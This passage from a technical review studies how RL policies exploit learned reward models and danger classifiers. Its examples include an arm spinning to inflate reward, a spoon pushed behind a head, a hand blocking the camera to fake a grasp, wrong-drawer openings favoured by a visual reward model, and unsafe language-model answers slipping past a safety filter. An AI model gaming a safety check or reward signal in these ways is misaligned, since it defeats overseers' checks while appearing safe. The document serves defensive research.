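- **Reliance on screen position.** If most labelled deaths happened lower down, the network may have learned where deaths occur instead of how close the Coyote is. Moving to the top then changed a correlate and left the hazard in place, which is correlate manipulation.
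- **An unfamiliar input.** The training frames may have included almost nothing from the top of the screen. The network's output there would then have been arbitrary, and it happened to be low.
- **Wrong labels.** The overseer may have marked some dangerous moves as safe, in which case the network learned what it was taught.

The repair suggests that wrong labels caused the failure. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames and retrained the network, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20. But they do not report where on the screen the mistakes were, and they did not retrain a network on the uncorrected labels for comparison. An even earlier version of the blocker had failed in different places, so retraining without the corrections might also have fixed this failure while introducing another that the agent did not find in time.

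A simple test could have separated the first two explanations by placing the Coyote at the same distance from the bird at several heights on the screen and comparing the network's outputs. If the network relied on position, its output would change with height even where training data were plentiful, whereas errors caused by unfamiliar input would appear only at heights the training data didn't cover. Without such a test, Road Runner shows that a policy can learn to exploit a danger classifier's blind spot, but not that the blind spot came from reliance on a correlate.

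### Blockers in Pong and in grid worlds

The same method stopped every catastrophe in Pong, where the researchers defined a catastrophe as the paddle going near the bottom of the screen. They tested the blocker on several agents it had not been trained on, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. All the agents still mastered the game.

Pong is an easier case than Road Runner in two ways. First, the hazard is the paddle's position on the screen, so an agent cannot make the paddle look safe without moving it out of danger. Second, the catastrophe-seeking agent received its special rewards for entering the zone only before the blocker was introduced. It still had the habit of entering the zone, but the ordinary game did not reward it for doing so, whereas in Road Runner, deaths that got past the blocker still raised the score.

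Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, trained similar blockers in small grid worlds. In one, an agent must cross an island without stepping into the water. During training, a basic agent entered the water 188 times without a blocker and 157 times with one. A hybrid agent, which first learned a model of the island and planned with it, entered the water 100 times without a blocker and 22 times with one.

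These results look poor compared with the blockers' test scores. After 1,000 supervised steps, a blocker trained on the basic agent's moves caught 96% of the dangerous moves in a held-out test, and one trained on the hybrid agent's moves caught all of them. If the first blocker had also caught 96% during training, 157 accidents would mean that the agent had attempted nearly 4,000 dangerous moves in 1,200 episodes. That is possible, because a blocked agent stays beside the water and can try again. The blocker may also have missed more moves in places that the human-supervised steps did not cover. Prakash and colleagues do not analyse which moves got through, so ordinary errors could explain the accidents as well as exploitation could.

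A held-out test would not distinguish these cases, for a reason Shmueli and Shperberg explain in their analysis of learned costs. A guarantee about true cost depends on how many dangerous events the model detects in the states the policy visits, and those states may differ from the recorded ones.

### Rewards learned from preferences

The most systematic experiments concern learned rewards. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) looked for cases where a reward model passes its tests but still produces bad behaviour. They used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

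Each task has a known true reward, which supplied the preference labels. The researchers mixed different amounts of random action into an expert policy to produce 324 runs of varying quality. Comparing every run with every other gave 52,326 preferences. A network $\hat r$ then learned to predict them through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in total reward into a probability:

$$P(\tau_B \text{ preferred to } \tau_A)=\frac{e^{\hat r(\tau_B)}}{e^{\hat r(\tau_A)}+e^{\hat r(\tau_B)}},$$

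where $\hat r(\tau)$ is the learned reward added up over run $\tau$. Finally, they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, with a million steps each, and averaged the results over three training runs. In the table, the figure for the policy trained on the learned reward comes first in each pair.

| Task | Test accuracy of reward model | Total learned reward | Success rate |
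|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 45.0 vs 3.4 | 10% vs 83% |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 277.2 vs 124.0 | 60% vs 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 16.6 vs 10.3 | 1% vs 97% |

The learned rewards in the table rule out failed optimisation as the reason the policies did badly in these three tasks. If training had failed to find behaviour that the reward model scores highly, the model would have scored the competent policy higher than the one trained on its rewards. It scored the worse policy much higher in all three tasks. Optimisation did fail in a fourth task, a simulated running robot, when the largest dataset was used. There, the reward model gave the competent policy 816 and the policy trained on its rewards only 191.

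In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Joint speed was slightly correlated with true reward in the recordings, so the model gave it a small positive weight. This barely mattered within the recordings, where the model correctly ranked a run in which the arm only folded up below one in which it reached the target. But the arm could move much faster than it did in the recordings. If speed had a weight of 0.01, to use invented numbers, it would add 0.02 to the predicted reward at a speed of 2 and 1 at a speed of 100. A small weight can therefore make a correlate worth changing if the robot can push it far beyond its usual range, whereas the two-valued correlate in the wrist camera example needed a large weight.

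### The spoon behind the head

The feeding robot learned a subtler mistake. Let $d$ be the spoon's position minus the mouth's along the line from the front of the face to the back of the head, so that $d$ is negative while the spoon is in front. The true reward has a term that rises as the distance shrinks, and the learned reward rises with the signed difference:

$$\text{true: } -|d| \qquad\qquad \text{learned: } +d.$$

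The true term, $-|d|$, and the learned term, $+d$, are equal while the spoon is in front of the mouth. Nearly all the recorded runs approached from the front, so the data hardly distinguished the two. Ten centimetres past the mouth, however, the true term is −10 and the learned term is +10, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the head and beyond it.

Tien and colleagues then removed what they call distractor features, inputs such as joint angles and speeds that have no effect on the true reward. In Reacher, the policy improved almost in proportion to the number removed. In Feeding, removing them did not help, because the model had learned the wrong function of a relevant feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Limiting a model to relevant features therefore doesn't guarantee a sound signal, which is a practical problem for the theoretical results that assume such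 a limit.

The Feeding result is less settled than the other two. The policy still succeeded 60% of the time, and success rose from 6% with 780 preferences to 44% with 7,140. In another experiment in the study, a reward model with access to all the relevant features led to 97% success. Tien and colleagues found that Feeding benefited from a larger reward network, which may explain the difference. In Itch Scratching, neither a larger network nor more data was enough, but it helped to add an input that directly indicated whether the robot had completed a scratch.

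They also hid the food from the reward model. The robot then learned to bring the spoon close to the mouth while spilling the food, and succeeded in 4% of runs. A policy with the same limited view succeeded in 99% when trained on the true reward, so the missing information mattered in the reward model but hardly at all in the policy. Kim and colleagues' danger classifier had the same defect, since its only input was colour and its labels were defined by temperature.

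Test accuracy predicted policy quality poorly throughout. With noisy preferences, some reward models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse policies than models with 0.985. In one comparison, Tien and colleagues measured how far a large and a small reward network were from the true reward, where 0 means equivalent. The large network was closer on the recorded states (0.210 against 0.233) but further away on the states that the trained policies visited (0.707 against 0.598).

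### How far these reward failures apply to danger

Danger classifiers can lead to behavior like the spinning arm's. If fast joint movement is slightly associated with safety in the recordings, a policy can lower predicted danger by moving faster than any recorded policy did.

The error in the spoon example would probably do no harm in a danger classifier. Suppose a tool always approaches a hand from one side in the recordings, and the classifier learns that danger rises with the tool's signed position. It would then predict even more danger once the tool had passed the hand. A policy trained to lower the prediction would move the tool back the way it came, which is safe. Training pushes a policy towards high predicted reward or low predicted danger, so an error matters only if it lies at that end of the learned function.

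The strength of the optimization pressure also differs. Training on a learned reward favours every further increase in that reward, whereas a cost constraint stops favouring lower predicted cost once the policy is within budget. The spinning arm might have spun only a little if its learned reward had only needed to reach a fixed threshold. However, a constrained policy is also trained on the ordinary task reward, which may favour staying near the hazard, as it did in Road Runner. Tien and colleagues' agents had no such second reward.

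### Calm water in a grid world

Tien and colleagues found correlates that were already in their data, while Chen, Toyer and Shkurti later planted their own in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024). "Offline" means the reward model learns from a fixed set of recordings before the policy starts training. In three of their benchmark's six small grid-world tasks, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and becomes calm when the agent stays still.

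In recordings of competent agents, which walk straight to the goal and stop, calm water is a good sign that the agent has arrived. But an agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. It therefore has full control over the correlate and can change it without penalty, and the correlate has no effect on the true reward. Chen and colleagues also limited poor runs to at most a tenth of the recordings, because real datasets contain few damaging failures. Recordings of dangerous situations are likely to contain few accidents for the same reason.

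Standard preference learning gave erratic results. On the simplest version of the task, the average return was 12.9, with a standard deviation of 8.2 over five training runs. On a version with a row of lava to cross, the average was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues attribute the spread to a few complete failures, in which the reward model learned the correlate instead of the goal. In a larger set of 25 runs, 6 failed.

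The planted correlate was available in every run and ruined about a quarter of them. An engineer who trained only one reward model would most likely have seen good behaviour and concluded that the method was safe. The experiment gives a rough estimate of how often training produces this kind of shortcut, but only for small grid worlds and one type of network.

Chen and colleagues' method selects for ranking the recordings that would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty. It keeps all the answers in a single ranked list and derives further preferences from it. With this method, 2 of 25 runs failed instead of 6, a difference that could be chance ($p=0.08$). More data also helped the standard method, though slowly. On the same type of recordings, some of its runs still failed with six times as many comparisons as the new method started with, and its results became as steady as the new method's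 only with ten times as many. The correlation in these recordings was imperfect, so extra data included more of the rare recordings in which it doesn't hold. If a correlate always matched the goal in the recordings, adding more of them would not help.

In the other three tasks, the correlate is the position of the goal or the colour of an object. For example, a key is usually yellow in training but can be any colour in testing. The agent cannot repaint the key, so these tasks test whether a reward model still works when the environment changes. Only the tasks with the glass of water test whether an agent produces the correlate itself.

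### The hand in front of the camera

In the cases so far, the labels were mostly right and the model generalised badly from them, but labels can also depend on a correlate. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method in which people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, a network learns a reward from their choices, and a policy trains on that reward. The clips keep coming from the current policy, so people see its behaviour as it develops. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

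OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that announced the work, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object. From that angle, people judging the clips could not tell that it wasn't grasping the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. The post gives neither success rates nor the frequency of the behaviour.

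This result involves a reward, but it is the closest of the simulated results to the wrist-camera example. The correlate is how the hand and the object line up in a two-dimensional image. This alignment usually accompanies a grasp, but the robot could also produce it by moving the hand a short way towards the camera. The reward model may have predicted the human judgements perfectly. Collecting fresh labels during training did not help, because the new labels were wrong in the same way.

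A danger classifier would have the same problem if its labellers judged from a single camera whether a hand was within reach of a blade. A policy could then learn arrangements in which the hand and blade only look far apart on screen, and the labellers would label those arrangements safe. Held-out tests would not reveal the error, because their labels would come from the same view. A second camera or a distance sensor would expose it, as the white lines did.

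### Constrained policies with a learned cost

Some recent studies train a constrained policy on a learned cost and also record the true cost, so they are closer to this report's subject than any of the reward experiments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) compares several ways to learn a cost from preferences between runs and from labels marking each run safe or unsafe. The table gives the true cost of the trained policies in three simulated navigation tasks, averaged over five training runs.

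| Task | Budget | Trained on true cost | Standard Bradley–Terry cost | Chirra and colleagues' method | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 8.2 | 18.5 |
| Push | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 20.1 | 34.9 |
| Button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 4.3 | 37.5 |

The policies trained on the standard learned cost met the constraint under that learned cost, but their true cost was 20% to 35% over budget. In three walking and running tasks, the same method ranged from slightly under budget to 18% over.

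Li and colleagues blame the shape of the learned cost distribution. One collision often leads to others, so a few runs have a very high true cost and raise the average. The Bradley–Terry model learns which runs are worse and which are unsafe, but not by how much. If nine runs cost 15 each and one costs 150, the average is 28.5, which exceeds a budget of 20. A learned model with its safety limit at zero might score the nine safe runs at −1 and the unsafe one at +3. It classifies every run correctly, but the average score is −0.6, so the policy appears to be within budget.

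Li and colleagues' remedy requires unsafe runs to score above zero by a margin, which raises the scores of the worst runs. The resulting policies stayed within budget on all three tasks. The remedy changes the loss without removing any feature from the model, so its success suggests that much of the excess cost came from miscalibration rather than manipulation of correlates. However, Li and colleagues did not test for correlates. They could do so by comparing predicted and true cost on both the original recordings and the final policy's runs. A gap of the same size in both would point to miscalibration, while a gap that grew as the policy trained would point to exploitation.

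One of their comparisons may show such growth. In the Goal task, a version of their method that trained its cost model once, on the recordings, ended at 22.7, while the version that kept updating the model with labels from the policy's own runs ended at 18.5. The fixed model apparently became less accurate as the policy moved away from the recordings, but the study does not show which features were responsible.

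Chirra and colleagues' method gave the opposite result: the learned cost was too cautious, as their theory predicts. In Li and colleagues' tests, the policies achieved little, with an average return of 5.8 in the Goal task, compared with 23.5 for the policy trained on true cost. Chirra and colleagues, however, report performance close to that achieved with a known cost in several simulated environments, including driving. Differences in tuning or in the type of feedback might explain why the two studies differ on how much the caution reduces performance. Neither group found a hidden hazard with this method.

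That is evidence that learned costs do not always fail. Part of the reason may be that Chirra and colleagues collect labels when the agent produces a run unlike earlier ones. A policy that started to turn its camera away, for example, would at first produce unusual runs, and an evaluator who could see the true hazard would label them unsafe. Labeling novel runs would not have helped in the grasping task, because the evaluator there could not see the true outcome.

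### Choosing the best output that passes a safety filter

A policy can benefit from a classifier's mistakes without aiming at low predicted danger. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a language system that writes $N$ answers to a prompt, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects and returns the remaining answer that a learned reward model scores highest. The paper defines safety hacking as returning an unsafe answer that passes the filter.

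Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of all answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer. The system returns an unsafe answer whenever at least one of these turns up, which has probability

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this probability is 63% for 100 answers and 99% for 500. The filter's error rate is the same in both cases, but a larger sample is more likely to include an error that the reward model scores highly.

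In their main experiment, Wachi and colleagues sampled up to 256 answers to each of 714 prompts, mostly requests designed to draw out harmful text. A separate classifier labelled answers as safe or unsafe, so the "true" criterion was itself a model. With one reward model, the share of unsafe answers rose from 9.1% for a single answer to 13.4% for the best of 256. With another, it fell to 6.8%, although the answers, filter and safety labels were the same. Almost all of the difference came from cases where both safe and unsafe answers passed the filter and the reward model chose between them.

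The filter is a danger classifier because it predicts whether an answer is unsafe, but the system only selects from fixed samples, so no policy learns. The researchers expect that a search that adapts to the filter's decisions could amplify errors more, but they did not test this. Their finding helps to explain the Atari results. In Road Runner, the blocker failed badly where its mistakes led to a higher score, while mistakes that led to low scores remained occasional. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing both the classifier's error rate and whether the task reward favours its errors.

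### Planted correlates and learned costs

The most direct experiment would train a constrained policy against a learned cost that includes a correlate the researchers planted and the agent can change, while recording the true cost separately. No study published by late 2026 appears to have combined all these features.

| Study | Type of signal | Planted correlate | Policy trained on the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
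| Saunders and colleagues | Danger | No | Yes |
| Tien and colleagues | Reward | No | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, water tasks | Reward | Yes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Danger | No | Yes |
| Wachi and colleagues | Danger, with a reward model | No | No, selection only |

Tetteh and Fleming's work with racing agents comes close, because a danger score from CLIP influenced training, but they kept the simulator's collision cost and did not plant a shortcut. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) argues that this kind of safety score measures its caption bank, the set of descriptions it compares with the image. If so, the wording of those descriptions would be the place to look for shortcuts.

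Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Spurious Tool Use* how to plant a cue and measure its effect, although their agents had neither a learned cost nor a learned reward. They trained a language model to answer 500 factual questions, usually with a web search, and 500 mathematics questions, usually with a Python program. Every factual question carried a tag that looked like a web-index label. After training, they gave the agent school mathematics problems with and without the tag. It searched the web 40.1% of the time with the tag and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the extra searches.

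The shortcut did not always form. Adding tags that suggested programming to the mathematics questions in training caused few needless uses of Python. Yang and colleagues connect this with progress on the task, since the agent got much better at the factual questions but hardly improved at the mathematics. If the same holds for constrained policies, a danger classifier could look robust after a short or unsuccessful training run because the agent had not yet learned enough to exploit it.

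Their paired test would need little change to work with a danger classifier's lighting cue. Researchers could first measure how much the lamp alters predicted danger. They could then train two policies on the same classifier and budget, one that can reach the lamp and one that cannot, and compare how often a hand is within reach of the tool under each policy.

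## Robot policies trained against visual reward models

The closest robot experiments use a learned reward model instead of a danger classifier. A visual reward model scores how well a robot is doing a task, based on camera images and a written instruction. In *Large Reward Models*, for example, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train reward models on recordings in which later frames count as more progress, freeze them, and use their scores to improve a robot policy. They then judge the policy by how often it succeeds.

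In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies against visual reward models. The robots completed the task more often but also acted on the wrong object more often, a failure that a rising success rate can hide.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In the main task, a simulated arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. A run counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm fails the task and pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further. The remaining failures are classed as other failures, and in most of them the arm gets little done. These labels come from the simulator's joint positions, which the reward models do not receive.

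Luo and colleagues started with a diffusion policy, a network that refines random noise over several steps into a short series of movements. It had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. They then trained it with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 runs each. The reward came from Robometer, a model that receives eight frames of a run and estimates the probability that the robot has succeeded. The control used the same starting policy, training method and number of runs, but its reward was how far the middle drawer was open at the end, as measured directly by the simulator and divided by 54 mm.

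Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test runs and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

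All five training runs on Robometer increased both outcomes. The small rise in wrong-object failures under the control could be chance. The rise under Robometer was 9.2 points larger than under the control (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0), and three more training runs with each reward gave a similar result. The policies trained on Robometer and on the completion signal ended up about equally far from the starting policy, so the difference is not explained by one group changing more. The pattern is also the same if the 20 mm limit is replaced with any limit from 5 to 40 mm.

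In a second set of training runs, on another drawer layout, Luo and colleagues started from a policy that had already been trained on learned rewards. They compared 2,560 pairs of attempts from before and after the new training. Failures other than wrong-object failures became successes in 302 pairs and wrong-object failures in 189. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Mostly, the policy had started opening drawers where it had previously done nothing useful, though it sometimes opened the wrong one.

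If task success is the true reward, this is not reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which requires the true reward to fall. If opening the wrong drawer were as bad as opening the right one is good, the two changes would roughly cancel out. Averaging the two outcomes would be the wrong measure for a safety problem, such as a robot that finishes more jobs but also hits more people.

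### The same policies on a physical arm

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies, without further training, on a real Franka Research 3 arm with a cabinet that matched the simulated one. Each row of the table covers 120 trials, and each row for a trained policy combines three training runs.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on a reward | 10.8% | 8.3% |
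| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The rate of wrong-object failures was 14.2 percentage points higher for the Robometer policies than for the control policies, with an interval from 4.2 to 25.0. Each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, and each control policy did so in 3 to 5. The evidence that Robometer increased success is weaker, because the gain of 6.7 points has a margin of error of 9.2. The physical trials show that a behavior learned in simulation can carry over to a real robot, but not that a policy would learn it while training on one.

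### How a good overall score hid the problem

On the starting policy's runs, Robometer separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.850, meaning that a random success scored higher than a random failure 85% of the time. For successes and wrong-object failures alone, the AUC was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

The two figures fit together exactly. Every pairing of a success with a failure involves either a wrong-object failure or another failure, so the overall AUC is a weighted average:

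$$\text{AUC}_{\text{overall}}=w\cdot\text{AUC}_{\text{wrong object}}+(1-w)\cdot\text{AUC}_{\text{other}}.$$

The terms on the right compare successes with each kind of failure separately, and the weight $w$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The starting policy had 72 of these and 352 other failures, so $w$ is 0.17. Robometer separated successes from the other failures well, with an AUC of 0.914, and

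$$0.17\times 0.539+0.83\times 0.914\approx 0.850.$$

The overall AUC is a poor measure of how well Robometer detects the failures that training later made more common. It would have been 0.76 even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, and 0.93 if it had separated the two perfectly. On the other drawer layout, Robometer tended to score wrong-object failures above successes (AUC 0.372), although its overall AUC was 0.813. Of its 16 highest-scoring runs there, 13 were wrong-object failures.

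A counterfactual test shows what Robometer was missing. Luo and colleagues scored the same recordings again with a different instruction.

| Instruction | Runs that opened the middle drawer | Wrong-object failures (upper drawer) |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer's scores depend on the kind of task, dropping sharply when the instruction is about a cup. They hardly depend on which drawer the instruction names, and opening the middle drawer scores higher even when the instruction names the top one. An opening drawer is a correlate of success here, and the arm can produce it by opening any drawer.

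A reward model's score can also depend on how the instruction is worded. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions for 2,390 robot recordings without changing their meaning. Depending on the kind of rewording, two RoboReward models gave the same recording both a failing and a passing score in 3% to 11% of cases. For one general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the figure reached 61%. The policy cannot exploit this because the robot cannot reword its own instruction, but the engineer's choice of wording determines which scoring errors the policy trains on.

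### False positives during training on a real robot

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had already found that wrong-object errors affect training. In *Robometer*, the paper that introduced the model, they trained a policy on a physical arm to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table, with a reward model deciding when each attempt had succeeded. RoboReward reported success 51 times, and 45 of those reports were wrong. It often gave full marks when the arm had moved some other object. Robometer reported 18 successes, all of them correct. The policy's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer. It also rose with RoboReward, to 55%, even though most of that model's reports of success were false.

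In a two-stage task, the arm had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. It tended to drop the corn beside the pot, and RoboReward often scored this 5 out of 5, so the arm moved on to the lid stage. After training, the arm often dropped corn into various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate was still 20%. With Robometer, the success rate reached 70%.

Robometer did worse on the drawers than on the dish rack. It counted a run as a success if it put the probability of success above 0.6. In a set of simulated drawer runs, this test accepted 89% of the wrong-object failures and 73% of the successes. One likely reason is that a bowl looks different from the other things in a dish rack, while the drawers differ mainly in position. Robometer's training data already included videos paired with the instruction for a different task, but Luo and colleagues recommend adding videos in which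 a robot performs the right action on the wrong object. The number of false positives in one scene is a poor guide to the number in another, especially if the robot can make different mistakes in each.

### Which outcomes become more common

The misjudged failures grew even though Robometer scored them slightly below successes. A simple model of training explains this. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

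$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\Big].$$

Here $\tau$ is a complete run, and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Now define a reweighted policy

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r(\tau)/\beta}\big].$$

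Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi_\beta$. The best policy is therefore $\pi_\beta$, which makes each run more or less common according to the exponential of its reward.

The share of runs with outcome $c$ changes from $p_0(c)$ to

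$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}\mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}\;\approx\;p_0(c)\Big(1+\frac{\bar r_c-\bar r}{\beta}\Big).$$

Here $\bar r_c$ is the mean reward of runs with outcome $c$, and $\bar r$ is the mean over all runs. The approximation holds for weak optimisation. An outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean. On the starting policy's drawer runs, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. Most runs were low-scoring failures, so successes and wrong-object failures were both far above average and grew at nearly the same rate.

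Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. Their exact formula for the change contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the model already agrees, so reweighting cannot increase agreement in a model that never agrees. They also show that the average can mislead under strong optimisation, because a few answers with very high rewards may dominate.

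This happened in a restricted version of the drawer task, in which training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences for a frozen policy. In one training run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 test runs, while successes fell from 12 to 4. The highest-scoring attempts involved the wrong drawer, so the policy settled on that drawer. Here, an engineer who tracked the success rate would have noticed the problem.

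The restricted version also allows a closer test of the formula. Across 26 settings, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. The formula is less accurate for full training. Given the reward gained in training on Robometer, it predicts a 7.2-point rise in wrong-object failures, but the measured rise over eight training runs was 10.2 points. Unlike reweighting, which only changes how often existing behaviours occur, full training can also produce new ones.

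### Predictions on a stacking task

Luo and colleagues tested the rule in advance on a second simulated task, in which the arm has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy, either blue or almost the same red, lies beside the cube. Stacking the decoy instead is a wrong-object failure.

The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position. When the researchers swapped the cubes, the arm largely kept reaching for the same place. A decoy stack therefore replaces a target stack, so the relevant comparison is between their scores. With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to cubes from the second position, whichever cube was there. With the blue decoy, the cube's colour mattered more. The researchers fixed one prediction for each of three arrangements before training.

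| Target's position | Decoy | Mean score: decoy stacked | Mean score: target stacked | Predicted increase in decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Near-red | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | about 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first arrangement, a control trained on correct stacking produced no decoy stacks, so the task did not force the error. Swapping the two near-red cubes was enough to lower the rate of decoy stacks from 69% to zero. An engineer who tested only the second arrangement would have concluded that Robometer was safe to use.

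The predictions depended on choosing the right comparison. The average score over all runs, including those without a stack, was between 0.30 and 0.34. Decoy stacks scored above that in all three arrangements, so the rule for the drawer task would have predicted an increase in each and been wrong in two. Luo and colleagues avoided this error by studying how the starting policy chose a cube. On a new task, an engineer would have to work out which behaviours replace each other before relying on the rule.

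### A check before training

The rule leads to a procedure that an engineer can carry out before any training:

1. Run the starting policy on a set of test cases.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they compete with.

The check takes 120 to 512 runs, while training a policy once takes 5,040. It gave the right answer for all nine of the study's full training experiments, seven of which the researchers predicted beforehand. It also works on real camera images. In the physical trials of the starting policy, Robometer's mean score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall.

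The check can find only failures that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy produces at least occasionally. It would miss a behaviour that appears only during training.

### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues also changed the reward so that moving the wrong object earned nothing. After each simulated run, their software takes the eight frames meant for Robometer, returns every object that the instruction does not mention to its starting position, and renders the frames again, leaving the arm and the target as they were. If the arm opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position, and Robometer gives a low progress score. This needs no labels and no retraining of the reward model.

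On the starting policy's drawer runs, the mean score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, so the check predicted no increase. The table gives the results after training, with ranges where there were several training runs.

| Reward | Stacking: successes, decoy stacks (of 128) | Drawer: successes, wrong-object failures (of 512) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24, 26 | 88, 72 |
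| Frames rendered again with objects put back | 102–106, 0 | 159–162, 72–92 |
| Frames rendered again, nothing put back | 1–29, 47–91 | 145, 133 |
| No reward if another object moves | Not tested | 25, 29 |

The control that re-rendered the frames without moving anything still increased wrong-object failures, so the improvement came from putting the objects back. Cancelling the reward whenever another object moved more than 1 mm also failed. The arm had nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful runs, so nearly every success lost its reward. On the physical arm, the policies trained with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%, close to the control's results.

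The method needs a simulator that can restore each object separately. It also removes evidence of side effects. If an arm knocks over a vase on its way to the drawer, the new frames show the vase upright, and the policy loses no reward for breaking it. A danger classifier would need frames that show the vase as the robot left it. One should restore the correlate instead, for example by rendering the scene from a fixed camera angle however the robot has turned its wrist, and leave the hand and the tool where they were.

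### From task reward to predicted danger

The same mathematics applies to a danger classifier if the reward becomes $r-\lambda\hat c$, where $\lambda$ is again the multiplier and $\hat c$ the predicted cost. For weak optimisation, a hazardous behaviour $h$ then grows when

$$\bar r_h-\bar r\;>\;\lambda\,\big(\bar{\hat c}_h-\bar{\hat c}\big).$$

When two competing behaviours earn the same task reward, the one that the classifier scores as safer becomes more common. A behaviour that earns more task reward than its competitor can become more common even if the classifier scores it as somewhat more dangerous.

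This is an inference from the formula, not a finding. Luo and colleagues trained policies on task rewards without a cost budget, and their policies' failures injured nobody. Robometer is also not a danger classifier. Liang and colleagues write that they did not train it to predict safety-critical states, and they suggest adding a separate output for those states.

In the wrist-camera example, suppose the starting policy works close to the hand with the camera facing it in 80% of runs, works close with the camera turned away in 10% and backs off in 10%. The multiplier stays at 1, so the three behaviours score 0.023, 0.794 and 0.399 respectively. The table shows what the formula would imply as optimisation gets stronger.

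| Strength $1/\beta$ | Close, camera facing hand | Close, camera turned away | Back off | Mean predicted cost | True hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.79 | 90% |
| 1 | 69% | 19% | 13% | 0.69 | 87% |
| 3 | 38% | 48% | 15% | 0.42 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 98% | 2% | 0.11 | 98% |

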